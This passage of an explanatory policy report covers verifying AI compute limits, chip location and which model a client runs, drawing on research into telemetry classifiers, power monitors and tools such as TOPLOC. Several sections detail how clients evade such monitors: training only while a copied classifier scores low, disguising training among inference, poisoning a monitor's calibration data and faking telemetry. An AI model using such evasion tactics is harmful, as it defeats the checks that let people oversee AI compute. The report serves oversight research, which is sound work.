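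The cloud company can learn more from telemetry, the readings that chips produce about their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings available on NVIDIA's chips, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from all other uses. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, without access to the model or its data.

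They then tried to evade the classifier over five rounds, retraining it after each one. The most successful attackers had a copy of the classifier. In one tactic, they trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 per cent, and switched to other work when it rose. Such tactics evaded detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on related attacks, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of new attacks of this kind.

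The classifier also mistook other work for training 3 per cent of the time. If that rate held for every 30-second window, a chip that ran only inference would produce about 88 false flags a day. A 4.6-hour training run would fill nearly 550 windows in a row, so an auditor could ignore scattered flags and look for long runs of them. If a client broke its training into short bursts, the auditor would find it harder to tell them from false flags.

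A client that rents its chips usually can't change the readings the cloud company takes, but one that owns its machines controls the software that reports them. Such a client could invent the readings or replay a recording of permitted work while the chips did something else, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and no classifier can detect training from false data.

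### Measuring power from outside

The auditor can measure the electricity that goes into the chips instead of relying on the client's software. Training tends to draw more power than inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites work by Latif and colleagues in which training used about 97 per cent of the available power, compared with 79 per cent for inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updates the weights.

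They also tried to disguise training in four ways. The hardest to detect was LoRA mixed with a large amount of inference. A classifier trained on only the other disguises caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A separate rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the example, even the smallest slowdown would lengthen the fine-tuning run from 4.6 hours to 6.3. That is more than the 5.8 hours the client had hidden, so the client would need to finish on another day. But a client with real customers could lose less speed by mixing training with their requests instead of fake ones.

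A classifier has to recognise prohibited work, even in new disguises. A monitor can instead learn what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart suggested this in 2024, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it on one H200. The monitor learned from recordings of a small model answering requests and of the chip standing idle. It then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

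The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six false alarms an hour. At that rate, a cluster of 64 busy chips would produce almost 10,000 false alarms a day.

The monitor also depends on the recordings used to set the alarm's sensitivity containing no training. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used for this, the monitor missed all hidden training that shared the chip with inference. It still flagged ordinary training, so a test with only ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor with disguised training as well as ordinary training.

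A meter on every chip is expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which makes their combined power use rise and fall roughly once a second. The paper's method tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

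In simulations, the monitor detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period, or about three false alarms a day. Combining many periods reduces the false alarms. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid 13 per cent of runs for a full day, but in a small experiment it required 93 per cent more compute to train the model equally well. A longer run also gives the monitor more chances to detect it.

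These results probably don't apply to a small fine-tuning job in a large data centre, because the simulated training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. A client could also install a battery that smooths out the fluctuations in power draw. The auditor would then have to put the meter between the battery and the chips.

### How much work can power reveal?

To check a limit on the amount of training, an auditor must work out how much compute was used as well as recognise that training took place. The auditor can't simply calculate this total from the electricity used, because the energy needed for each operation varies with the number format, the chip's speed and voltage, and even the values in the calculation. The client can choose all of these.

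Kimpson and colleagues consider a client that declares some work and hides the rest. The hidden work, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak rate, can be as large as:

*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*ₕ + overhead

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work might need from *r*₀ to *r*₁ units of energy per operation, while the hidden work needs *r*ₕ. The last term covers uncertainty about fans, idle chips and other overhead. The client runs its declared work with as little energy as possible, lets the auditor assume that it needed much more, and uses the difference for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

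On A100 chips, the meter could at worst miss 1.16 times as much work as the machine could do if it spent the whole period on declared work. The ratio can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. This worst case assumes that every condition favors the client at once. In a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to use the same energy as honest work, the hidden share was at least 0.41. It fell to 0.059 under their strictest assumptions, which included an auditor who could re-run the declared work under the same conditions.

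If the 64-chip cluster behaved the same way, a hidden share of 0.41 would allow five of the fine-tuning runs every day. A share of 0.059 would allow only 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, which is slightly too little for one run a day but enough for 23 runs over 30 days. A power meter is therefore more useful for showing that a client did not use most of its cluster for secret training than for enforcing a ban on small jobs.

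### Limiting the network

Training on many chips also produces a lot of network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari found that data passing between chips helped their classifier detect at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept this traffic and compare it with the work the client declared, but they have yet to find a reliable way to do the comparison.

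Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The text of requests and answers needs very little bandwidth. In training, by contrast, groups that work on the same model may have to exchange a correction for every weight, which is 140 gigabytes per update for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. The slow connections would let each group answer requests but prevent many groups from training a large model together efficiently. They would not prevent the fine-tuning run in the example, which needs only 64 chips and so fits within one group.

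### Receipts and licences from the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al.) proposes producing the receipts mentioned earlier by putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. This processor could combine receipts from many chips into one signed statement that does not reveal the exact total. The enclosure would erase the key that signs these statements if someone tried to open it.

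The second processor could also enforce a limit. In one version of the proposal, the chip would stop working unless its owner installed an update regularly, for instance every three months. Another version would require a valid licence for any computation above a certain size.

Suppose a client with 100 chips has a monthly limit of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A licence could give each chip 2 × 10²¹ operations, which it would use up in 23 days at its peak rate. But a simple counter would include inference, and the limit in the draft contract covers only training, fine-tuning and distillation, so the processor would have to distinguish this work from inference. This should be easier from inside the enclosure than by monitoring a power cable, though distillation could still look like ordinary inference on one chip and ordinary training on another.

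These chips do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues still wrote that tamper-resistant counters and trustworthy monitoring software for AI chips "do not yet exist".

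The table shows how close each kind of evidence is to practical use.

| Evidence | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours the client rented | In everyday use |
| Telemetry read by a cloud company | Whether rented chips were probably training | The readings exist; the classifier is a research tool |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the client's records are plausible | Possible on a small scale; no site that rival states would both trust |
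| Current probe on a chip | Whether that chip was training or doing undeclared work | Tested on single chips |
| Power meter for a facility | Whether one large training run dominated the load | Tested in simulation |
| Slow outside connections | That groups of chips could not easily train together | Proposal based on existing technology |
| Signed receipts | How many operations each chip performed | Proposal |
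| Expiring chip licences | That a chip could not exceed its allowance | Proposal |

Baker and colleagues expect several methods together to be much harder to defeat than any single one. But few commercial clients would accept probes, meters and inspectors for a 4.6-hour job, so with most clients a developer will have to rely on bills, logs and occasional audits.

### The EU's one-third rule

Some companies already have to count the compute they use to modify a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

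The company that modifies the model must calculate the compute. The guidelines describe two methods, which match the formulas above. One uses the chips and their running time, and the other uses the model's size and the number of training tokens. The guidelines do not require an outside auditor to confirm the result, although the Commission can demand a provider's documentation.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold. It is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

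The threshold can depend heavily on what the client knows about the original training. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is not in the systemic-risk category and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 64-chip cluster would need about 950 days to reach. If the client knew neither the compute nor enough about the training to estimate it, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the cluster would reach in 15 days.

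Either way, the billion-token run is far too small to count. The rule is meant to identify companies that have practically built a new model. A developer that wants to prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's safeguards needs a contract that sets a much lower limit or bans fine-tuning.

### Several suppliers

A client can divide its work so that no cloud company sees all of it. Until January 2025, for example, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that split a run between two cloud companies, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each, would have exceeded the threshold, but neither company's records alone would have shown it.

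Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that such splitting can be detected if every cloud company can recognise training on its own chips. As with token quotas, someone would still have to combine the companies' figures. A contract can help by requiring the client to name all its suppliers and authorise them to send their records directly to the auditor.

A dishonest client could leave one off the list. The fine-tuning run needs only 292 chip-hours, which would cost less than $900 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. An auditor checking the client's payments might not notice such a small sum, and an employee could pay it with a personal card. Splitting a very large run is harder, because the bills are larger and the sites have to exchange data. But Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across several sites are making it easier.

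### Undeclared chips

How many hidden chips a client needs to evade compute accounting depends on the limit. To perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it would need about 3,200 chips like those in the example, which are expensive and use a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips through the supply chain is a more reliable way to find hidden chips than searching for secret data centres. Suppliers can also try to check where their chips are.

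The fine-tuning run would take a single server with eight chips about 36 hours. A company could put such a server in an ordinary equipment room, and measuring power use or tracking large shipments would be very unlikely to reveal it.

A client with readable weights can copy them to such a server while its declared chips run exactly as recorded, but a client with only sealed weights could not open them there. A low limit on fine-tuning is therefore much easier to enforce by controlling the weights than by counting compute.

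### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly measured compute limit allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, 2 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve after three years what took about 4.5 × 10²⁴ at the start. Across the plausible range, the three-year gain could be anywhere from about 6-fold to 150-fold. The estimate is for training models from scratch, and progress in fine-tuning may be faster or slower.

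*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise compute thresholds quickly. It notes that the European Commission can already change the FLOP thresholds in the AI Act without the full approval of Parliament. It suggests lowering a threshold when a new model uses less compute to match the previous best on a broad set of tests.

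A contract could use a similar test, or lower the limit each year. A fixed schedule is easier for an auditor to apply, but algorithms may improve faster or slower than the schedule allows for. A yearly review would be more accurate, though the client would want a say in it, since a lower limit could stop planned work.

For inference, the developer could limit tokens instead of FLOP. More efficient software would then reduce the client's costs without letting it process more tokens. Each token might still become more useful as people learned to get better answers from the same model.

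## How can a supplier know where the chips are and who uses them?

Compute accounting covers only the chips an auditor knows about, and a buyer can move chips after the sale. For a chip maker such as NVIDIA, this is mainly an export-law problem. The United States forbids sales of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, but a trader in another country can often buy them legally and send them on. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

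A supplier that wants to prevent this has to know where its chips are. It also has to know who uses them, because a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

### Measuring distance by delay

Suppose a supplier wants to confirm that the chips it sold to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur are still there. It uses a trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark server.

1. The server sends a chip a random number and starts a timer.
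2. The chip signs the number with a key that never leaves it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km from Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

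The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up. Nobody can predict the random number, so the owner can't prepare the answer in advance, and only the chip holds the key, so a closer machine can't answer for it. So a smuggler in Shanghai can't make a chip there seem to be in Malaysia. An owner in Malaysia could add enough delay to make Shanghai a possible location, but Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this would look suspicious.

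Honest replies are often slow too, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks delay traffic. The server can send 100 challenges and use only the fastest reply, since every reply gives a valid upper limit on the distance and the fastest gives the lowest one.

Signing also takes time. If the chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, a reply that would have taken 10 milliseconds takes 15, and the limit on the chip's distance rises to 1,500 km. The server can safely subtract the 5 milliseconds only if the chip could not have signed any faster. Alternatively, the chip can combine the random number with a secret number it has already prepared, send the result at once, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

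The calculation also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. Building such a chain across several countries would be difficult, but a supplier can allow for it by using the higher speed in the formula.

One server may not be enough, because the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server but doesn't show its direction. Replies to several servers narrow the location to the area within range of all of them. For example, a chip that answers a server in Bangkok within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 km of it, but could still be in China, since the southern tip of Yunnan province is about 820 km away. If the same chip also answers a server in Penang, Malaysia, within 15 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of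 Penang. The nearest part of mainland China is about 1,700 km from Penang, so the chip can't be there.

A chip that does not reply could be in a warehouse, under repair, on an isolated network or in China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay checks provide little information while chips are in transit or storage before installation. It suggests starting with these checks, then sending an inspector or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. If half the chips at a site stop replying on the same day, the supplier has a good reason to visit. A sales contract could require the owner to explain any silence within a few days and treat failure to do so as a breach.

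Someone who extracted a chip's key could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer on behalf of the chip in China.

Developers could add the same check to attestation for sealed weights. The key server would release a decryption key only if the chip also answered a nearby server quickly enough. If a contract limited a model to a data centre in Frankfurt, a 1-millisecond reply to a server in the city would show that the chip was within 100 km of that server, but not whether it was in the permitted data centre or another one across town.

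### Other ways to locate a chip

The law-journal article *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts location methods into those that rely on the device's own report, those based on network structure and those based on delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which machines regularly check that their neighbours are still there. The supplier would not learn the machines' exact location, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. The table compares these methods with inspections.

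| Method | What the supplier learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A precise position | The signals rarely reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake |
| Network address | Which network the chip connects through | The owner can route the connection through a permitted country |
| Checks between neighbours | That a group of machines is still together | Someone can move the whole group |
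| Signal delay | The greatest possible distance from a trusted server | The chip may be offline, or someone may have extracted its key |
| Video tour | What the camera shows | The owner can stage the scene or generate it with AI |
| On-site inspection | Which machines are there that day | Visits are expensive, and the owner can prepare for them |

Signal delay is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that it is precise enough for export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips, with servers rented from Google, but doesn't give the margin of error in kilometres. The demonstration is evidence that existing chips can perform the check, but it doesn't show how accurate the check would be across thousands of real data centres.

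In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signal-based checks were the cheapest way to verify location, according to Infobae. The alternatives it mentions are inspections and sworn statements by companies. It cites MIT Technology Review's view that signals are also the hardest to evade.

According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary software update would cost less than $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, even the higher figure is only $125 per chip a year, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

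### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the software will verify the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

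Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays an earlier Bloomberg report that NVIDIA had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its chip tracking if they wanted to become official partners. Until then, customers had mostly been free to choose whether to use it. Partners get preferred access to NVIDIA's chips, so these companies have a strong reason to agree.

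The new rule still does not appear to cover a university or manufacturer that buys chips for its own use. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists university purchases among the routes by which restricted chips reach China. A smuggler could therefore avoid the requirement by posing as a university or manufacturer.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how the tool works. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program can take readings from the chips but cannot change anything, and it sends the readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and on the latter two generations it also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine and correctly configured. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026),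 which relays a report by The Register, the readings include power use, temperature, hardware condition, configuration and network delay, and are signed with a certificate built into the chip.

How hard this is to cheat depends on who measures the delay. If NVIDIA's server times the reply, the customer can only lengthen the delay. If the program on the customer's machine does the timing, a customer who controls that machine might be able to report a shorter delay. In December 2025, an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, TRT World reported. That is compatible with the safer design, in which the server does the timing, but TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits or when the requirement will start.

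NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is not many by the standards of the trade, because a single importer, whose ownership C4ADS traces, bought $4.6 billion worth of hardware. At an illustrative $40,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, that sum would buy 115,000 GPUs.

NVIDIA will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still in their authorised locations. These visits could make the software much more useful, because an inspector can request an attestation from a machine in the rack, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have produced one. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. NVIDIA's most obvious sanction would be to stop selling them chips.

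### A permitted building and a forbidden user

A location check can succeed every time even if someone the supplier is not allowed to serve uses the chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 GPUs, all in the right building, and rents 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Shenzhen. The parent's engineers can train a model on them from China. The signal delay would stay the same, because it depends on the distance between the server and the chip, not on where the user is.

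For several years, renting computing time on advanced chips in third countries to Chinese companies appeared to be legal. US rules barred exports of the chips to those countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not explicitly cover renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rapid rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

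In November, BIS (2026) changed its policy with a rule on remote access, which took effect on the 19th. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country on the same US list. The list includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data centre also needs permission to begin such a service with chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing such a service have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

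The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

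This threshold limits computing speed but not the total amount of work. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected data centres for separate jobs might therefore stay below the threshold at each.

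The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion especially likely. Companies with a US parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies.

### Checking the customer's customer

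Chip suppliers now depend on cloud companies to find out who rents the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects a supplier to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping anything.

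In the Malaysian example, the data centre would ask the Singapore company for its registration documents and a list of its owners. It would then trace each owner to the ultimate parent, compare the names with public registers, and check that the payments come from the company it has identified. The Shenzhen parent should be easy to find if the Singapore company answers honestly. But as with hosted models, a chain of holding companies or a private agreement can hide who really controls it.

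It is harder if the Singapore company has no Chinese owner but sublets the chips. The rule covers access through an intermediary, but the data centre sees only the intermediary's name on the contract. The data centre can prohibit resale without permission, or require the intermediary to carry out the same checks and hand over the results. It can also look for signs of resale. A small company that suddenly rents 1,000 GPUs but has no products or staff that would need them should have to explain why.

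The data centre should repeat its checks in case the customer company changes owners. Repeat checks may still miss a customer that starts working for someone else without changing its name or how it pays. Government disclosure rules may help with some of this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could reveal chips that a data centre had not declared, but not who was renting them.

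The investigations into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres and has been a major NVIDIA customer, illustrate how hard it is to establish where chips end up. US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Infobae reports that the US investigation is a criminal one into alleged smuggling to China. The allegations have not been proven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the US authorities.

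NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that it had studied all of Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". An accurate count would be good evidence that the chips were in place at the time, but it would not show who had rented them or where they went later. In April, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company, so any chips Megaspeed had in that building would presumably have had to move.

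### The two bills

The Chip Security Act, a bill about chip location, was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would oblige the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. This is the bill's main requirement, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal-based check or a periodic inspection. According to The Standard, chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

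Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, giving owners time to move incriminating equipment. The concern is reasonable, and the Commerce Department could address it by regulation without changing the bill.

By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. The last committee chairman who needed to approve it did so on 3 December. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

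The Remote Access Security Act would address who uses controlled chips by giving BIS explicit authority to regulate remote access to them, issue licences for that access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by early December. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

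Companies could challenge BIS's November rule because BIS issued it without waiting for the Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported the Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. The defence bill may make this less important. It also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against Chinese companies using chips in overseas data centres. NVIDIA says it supports a clear legal basis for the remote-access rules.

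### Is tracking feasible, safe and affordable?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls NVIDIA representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this" during private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it.

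NVIDIA's announcement two weeks later is stronger evidence than Foster's recollection, because a company that requires its customers to use location software evidently believes it works, at least for connected data centres whose operators cooperate. The bill allows inspections of isolated data centres.

The industry also worried about the deadline. The original bill gave companies 180 days, but major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a computer security researcher who supports location checks, replied that NVIDIA's chips already contain the key the checks would need. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months, so the one-year deadline in the revised bill seems achievable for recent chips.

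NVIDIA argued that hidden controls in its chips would make them less secure and drive away foreign customers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A delay check needs only a signed reply and reveals nothing about the customer's data.

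That answers the objection to delay checks better than it answers concerns about Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more data. Rahman and Tajdari found that readings such as power and temperature can show whether a chip is training a model, which a customer may not want its supplier to know. Customers can inspect the program's open code, but this does not limit what NVIDIA does with the readings once it has them. A tool that sent only signed replies would be easier to defend.

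Without a kill switch, a supplier can report a diverted chip and refuse further sales, but the chip will keep working. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Researchers have suggested similar licences, which expire, as a way to limit compute.

Industry groups also told Congress in July 2025 that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". The direct cost looks small. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to require ten more employees at BIS and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes companies' costs, but IAPS's estimates suggest that these would also be modest unless the Commerce Department required frequent inspections.

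Lost sales could cost much more, because foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. According to Transformer, Huawei was far behind in both quality and scale in September 2025, which would make switching expensive for most buyers. The risk will grow if Chinese chips improve.

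## How can a developer tell which model a client is running?

A chip can run any model that fits in its memory, so checking the chip's location doesn't show which model a client is using. Developers want to know this in two situations. In the first, the client cooperates and has to show that it runs the agreed model without changes. In the second, the developer suspects that a stranger's product contains its model, and can only send the product questions and read the answers.

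### Rerunning a sample of requests

A cooperating client with suitable hardware can use attestation to show which model it loaded. Without that hardware, it can keep records that let an auditor rerun its requests. Suppose a bank has agreed to run a developer's model unmodified on its own servers. For each request, the bank logs the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed, which is a number that fixes the software's random choices. An auditor picks entries at random, reruns the prompts through the original model on a trusted machine with the same settings and seeds, and compares the new answers with the logged ones.

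The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has all of these, so it can't check its provider this way. A developer checking its client already has the weights, but the bank has to supply the prompts and seeds, and it may not want outsiders to read its prompts. The auditor could work at the bank and report only the result, or send test requests that the bank can't distinguish from its customers'.

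Checking an answer takes less time than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the whole answer can feed it in at once and get the model's prediction for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts checking at three to five times faster than writing. Checking 1 per cent of the bank's requests this way would therefore add about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to its compute.

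The result is reliable only if the log records the answers users received. A dishonest bank could give its users answers from an altered model, run the original in the background and log the original's answers. The auditor should therefore get some answers directly from users, or from its own test account, and check that they match the log.

### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same model can produce different text, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a calculator that keeps four digits adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. On a real chip, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one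 prompt through a large Qwen model, with random choices switched off, gave 80 different answers.

Once two answers differ by one token, everything after it can differ too. The auditor therefore feeds the bank's actual answer into the original model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next with the same seed. In the *DiFR* tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Most mismatches occur where two tokens are almost tied and a tiny rounding difference changes which one is chosen.

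To set a threshold, the auditor collects results from honest runs on every combination of chips and software that the contract allows, and chooses a score that only a small share of those runs exceed, such as 1 per cent. Allowing more combinations widens the range of honest results, which makes it easier for a dishonest client to hide a change.

### Comparing internal values

An auditor can also compare the values a model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. It compresses each set into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the layer's values for those 32 tokens.

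The auditor reruns the text and compares the resulting values with those in the record. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits. The auditor rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the other digits differ too much on average.

Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with hidden instructions added to the prompt, including one to always praise tacos, had at least 67, and runs with another model had at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers set the thresholds after examining the honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the wide gap between honest and altered runs.

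*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this method when training a model with the help of computers its organisers did not trust. Checkers reran randomly chosen work, up to 100 times faster than it was first done, and penalised owners whose records failed. The owners could not predict which work would be checked, so they had a reason to do all of it honestly.

Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a different model, which is a serious limitation for a developer whose contract bans fine-tuning. The method also can't establish which model wrote the text, because a client could have a cheaper model write an answer and then run that answer through the agreed model to produce a valid record.

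### Comparing words under a shared seed

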